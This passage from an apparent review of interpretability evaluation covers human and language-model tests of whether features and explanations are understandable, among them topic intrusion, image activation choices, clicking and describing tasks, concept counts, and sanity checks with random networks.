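The second task, topic intrusion, tests whether the topics a model assigns to a document match people's judgement of what it is about. People read the document's title and opening sentences, then pick which of four topics doesn't belong. The model gives the other three high weight in the document. People's choices matched the model's topics well for a Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

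Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted new documents best, but people did worst with its topics on both tasks. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have less understandable topics. The test may explain part of this, because an intruder from one topic may fit quite well in a closely related one, so people can miss it even when the topic makes sense. But the results still show that statistical fit can't replace evidence from people.

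### Which photograph activates the feature?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, applied this kind of test to image classifiers. Participants saw reference images that activate a feature of InceptionV1 strongly and, in the main experiment, others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. With no reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. With synthetic images, generated by computer to activate the feature as strongly as possible, they were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

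These figures are close to an upper limit because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the feature's activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also tested less extreme cases in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They first ran the easy version on 767 features from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Scores with photographs were around 80% for every model, and larger, newer models did no better than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old.

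For two of the models, they then repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Participants could therefore recognise the images that activate a feature most without knowing how it responds to more ordinary ones. This is a serious limitation of feature names, because people usually choose them by looking at the most activating images.

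### Passing by elimination

People can also pass the two-photograph test without understanding the feature. Suppose the weakly activating reference images all show corn, and so does one of the new photographs. People can then correctly choose the other photograph by elimination, even if they don't know what the feature responds to.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for two of the nine models. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. If the test measured only understanding, participants would score 50%, the chance level. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

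| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with informative images | 83% | 80% |
| Score with nearly uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |

ResNet-50 scores higher than ViT-B/32 on the raw scores, but subtracting the baselines reverses their order. Colin and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use the raw scores to compare models.

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that people understand a share $k$ of the features and always answer correctly for those. For the rest, they rely on elimination and do as well as in the control test, with score $b$. Their overall score $s$ is then $k + (1 - k)b$, so

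$$k = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}.$$

This gives $0.23/0.40$, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and $0.264/0.464$, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32. By this measure the two models are about equally easy to understand. The control test therefore undermines the claim that ResNet-50 is more interpretable, but it is only weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two new tests that don't include a wrong answer people could rule out. They used the tests on six vision transformers, a common type of image model. Two of these, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and serve many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

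The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last representation. For each of 559 varied photographs, they tested the three features that mattered most to the model's classification. Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs. One group then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Another group described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

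The score for a click depends on $p$, the share of the photograph where the feature is no more active than at the clicked spot. If $p_\mu$ is the same share for a spot with average activation, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that activation is below average in a fraction $p_\mu = 0.7$ of a photograph. A click on a spot with higher activation than 85% of the photograph then scores 0.75, and a click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, or 0.4 here. The average would be even lower for a feature active in only a small area, so if anything, the scoring puts such features at a disadvantage.

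Descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the most active parts of the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP, a model that can compare text with images. Mismatched descriptions and images have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model.

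| Model | Clicks (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The heatmaps only estimate where a feature is active, so the researchers also rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. CLIP may be a biased judge of plausibility because it is also one of the six models tested, but six other judges gave similar results.

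Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them would have ranked this model first.

### What makes a feature easier to understand?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and the models' performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. There could still be a link, because with only six models a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, and the one between plausibility and performance at dividing images into regions was −0.77. More capable models might be somewhat harder to understand, and the results give no reason to expect that improving a model's performance will make its features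 easier to understand.

Two other properties did predict the scores. One was locality, which is 0 if a feature is equally active everywhere in an image and 1 if it is active at a single pixel. Its correlation with the scores was 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. A feature active only on a dog's ear is easier to name than one active across half the picture, where people have to guess what the active parts have in common.

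The other property was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. This agreement had a correlation of about 0.85 with the scores when the researchers measured it with odd-one-out judgements, but the correlation was lower and not significant with a second data set. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, didn't predict the scores.

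The finding about locality is tentative. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation is and how well people understand it. They compared individual units, while Colin and colleagues compared six averages, one per model. Locality could differ between models that are easy and hard to understand without being the reason. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and broad similarity may vary together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. DINOv3 is some evidence that locality matters, because its training explicitly encourages local features and it did much better than DINOv2 on the clicking test. An experiment that changed only the locality of a model's features would be more convincing.

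### Too many concepts

Someone who understands every concept in an explanation may still be unable to use them all at once. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations that give each concept a weight for each class. The weights of the concepts present in an image add up to a score for the class. For example, "bed" and "lamp" might both count towards "bedroom". The 125 participants marked which of the listed concepts were present in photographs and guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted. Some participants received example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

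| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The predictions in the first three rows come from the concepts that participants marked. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the model's actual output, so a participant who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Scores fell below that because participants marked different concepts from those in the annotations. The concepts had little or no advantage over example photographs, which took less time.

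When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32, whereas existing methods often used hundreds. The limit may be different for developers, who have more time and more reason to study an explanation than these participants.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation depend heavily on the probe dataset, the annotated pictures that researchers use to match a model's features to concepts. They explained the same scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different names. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The explanation for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with one dataset, but "plaything" and "road"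 with the other. Concept activation vectors for the same concept also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

A person could learn either explanation perfectly and pass a test on pictures from the same collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore advise using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

### Language models as judges

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have over 100,000 features. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using language models instead:

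1. One model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a feature, along with the activation on each token, and writes a description.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads only the description and some new texts, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Two later tests take less computation. In detection, the judge decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that both tests penalise descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature is active for all dogs, the description "black labradors" will miss most of the texts that activate it. A further test penalises descriptions that are too broad. A language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the test measures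 whether they activate the feature. "Animals" would do badly on this test, because a text about cats fits the description but doesn't activate the feature.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the method to images. They cut each photograph into patches, had a model caption every patch, and gave the captions to the explainer and simulator. The resulting scores didn't correlate with standard measures for sparse autoencoders, such as sparsity and accuracy in reconstructing activations, and those measures didn't correlate with each other. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that people didn't necessarily understand the results of topic models with good technical scores.

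How well language models agree with people depends on the task. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the task given to the judge, GPT-5-mini, for 30 features of a small language model. Their predictions matched the judge's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were, without seeing the automated scores. One agreed with the automated verdicts on 38 features and the other on 37. Both studies are small, and neither tests whether someone outside the field would understand the descriptions.

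Language models and people agreed less in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where three psychologists and a language model judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid.

| | Psychologists accepted it | Psychologists rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model accepted it | 103 | 183 |
| Language model rejected it | 35 | 402 |

The language model accepted about three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the model's choices. The model and the psychologists agreed on 70% of the candidates, compared with the 56% expected by chance given how many each accepted. A judge like this can shorten the list for people to check, but relying on it alone would have roughly doubled the number of accepted features.

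### Good scores for random networks

A high score would be hard to interpret even if the judge agreed perfectly with people. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of the features and did the fuzzing test. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random code each time it appeared.

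Features from a random network may score highly because the network responds consistently to the same word, even though it hasn't learned anything. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active for "horse", and a judge can describe it correctly. The score measures how well the description matches when the feature is active, so a high score doesn't show that training produced the feature.

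Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect when they measured whether each feature was active on a single token or many. In the trained model, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features in later layers were still active on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average scores can't show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that the autoencoders learn nothing.

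In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. Versions with such restrictions scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They did about as well as the fully trained ones when the researchers used features to detect concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and to edit what the model knows (0.73 against 0.72).

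In a separate test on artificial data with known features, most types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features but accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore score well on the usual measures and still miss most of the features.

The test items can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share features and their descriptions. By Chen's reconstruction, texts that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and texts that didn't had 3.6. A rule that ignored the description and just counted the marks, given the number that the software puts on inactive texts, had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

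The language models didn't seem to be using this clue, and Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score that a counting rule can beat is weak evidence that a description is good, just as 60% on the two-photograph test is weak evidence of understanding if people can reach it by elimination. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the description, and checking that the score drops when the descriptions are shuffled. In a version of the simulation test without these clues, the correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contained some information about the features but left most of the variation in activation unexplained.

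### What each test can support

These experiments measure four different things, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

| What the test measures | Example | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a name | Comparing different people's descriptions | People see the same pattern in the examples | Whether the feature responds to that pattern |
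| Prediction of activations | Choosing a photograph or clicking on one | People can tell when the feature is active, for inputs like those in the test | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Prediction of outputs | Guessing which scene the model will predict | People can anticipate the model's behaviour | Whether the explanation is what helped them |
| Success at a task | Solving chess positions after studying a concept | The explanation is useful for that task | Why it helped, and whether it will help with other tasks |

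Word intrusion is closest to the first kind, since it tests whether people see a common theme, although they don't have to name it. Most automated scores are of the second kind, with a language model in place of the person. Some newer tests also change the feature's strength and check whether the description fits the text the model then writes.

People can predict a model's outputs without understanding any of its features. A good classifier usually labels a photograph of a kitchen "kitchen", so someone who ignores the explanation and names the scene will often be right. A fair test needs a comparison group that gets no explanation, or photographs that the model mislabels. People can also understand features without being able to predict outputs, as happened in the study of saliency maps by Alqaraawi and colleagues.

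Success at a task matters most to a pragmatist, but it is the hardest result to interpret. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions may have improved through practice alone. To test this, researchers could give a second group equally unusual positions that don't share a concept and see whether that group improves as much.

None of these tests shows by itself that a name is accurate in the sense Marconato and colleagues require. If the only red objects in the reference and test images are sports cars, people can label a feature that responds to red as "sports car" and still predict its activations perfectly. The test will reveal the mistake only if its designer has thought of "red" as an alternative.
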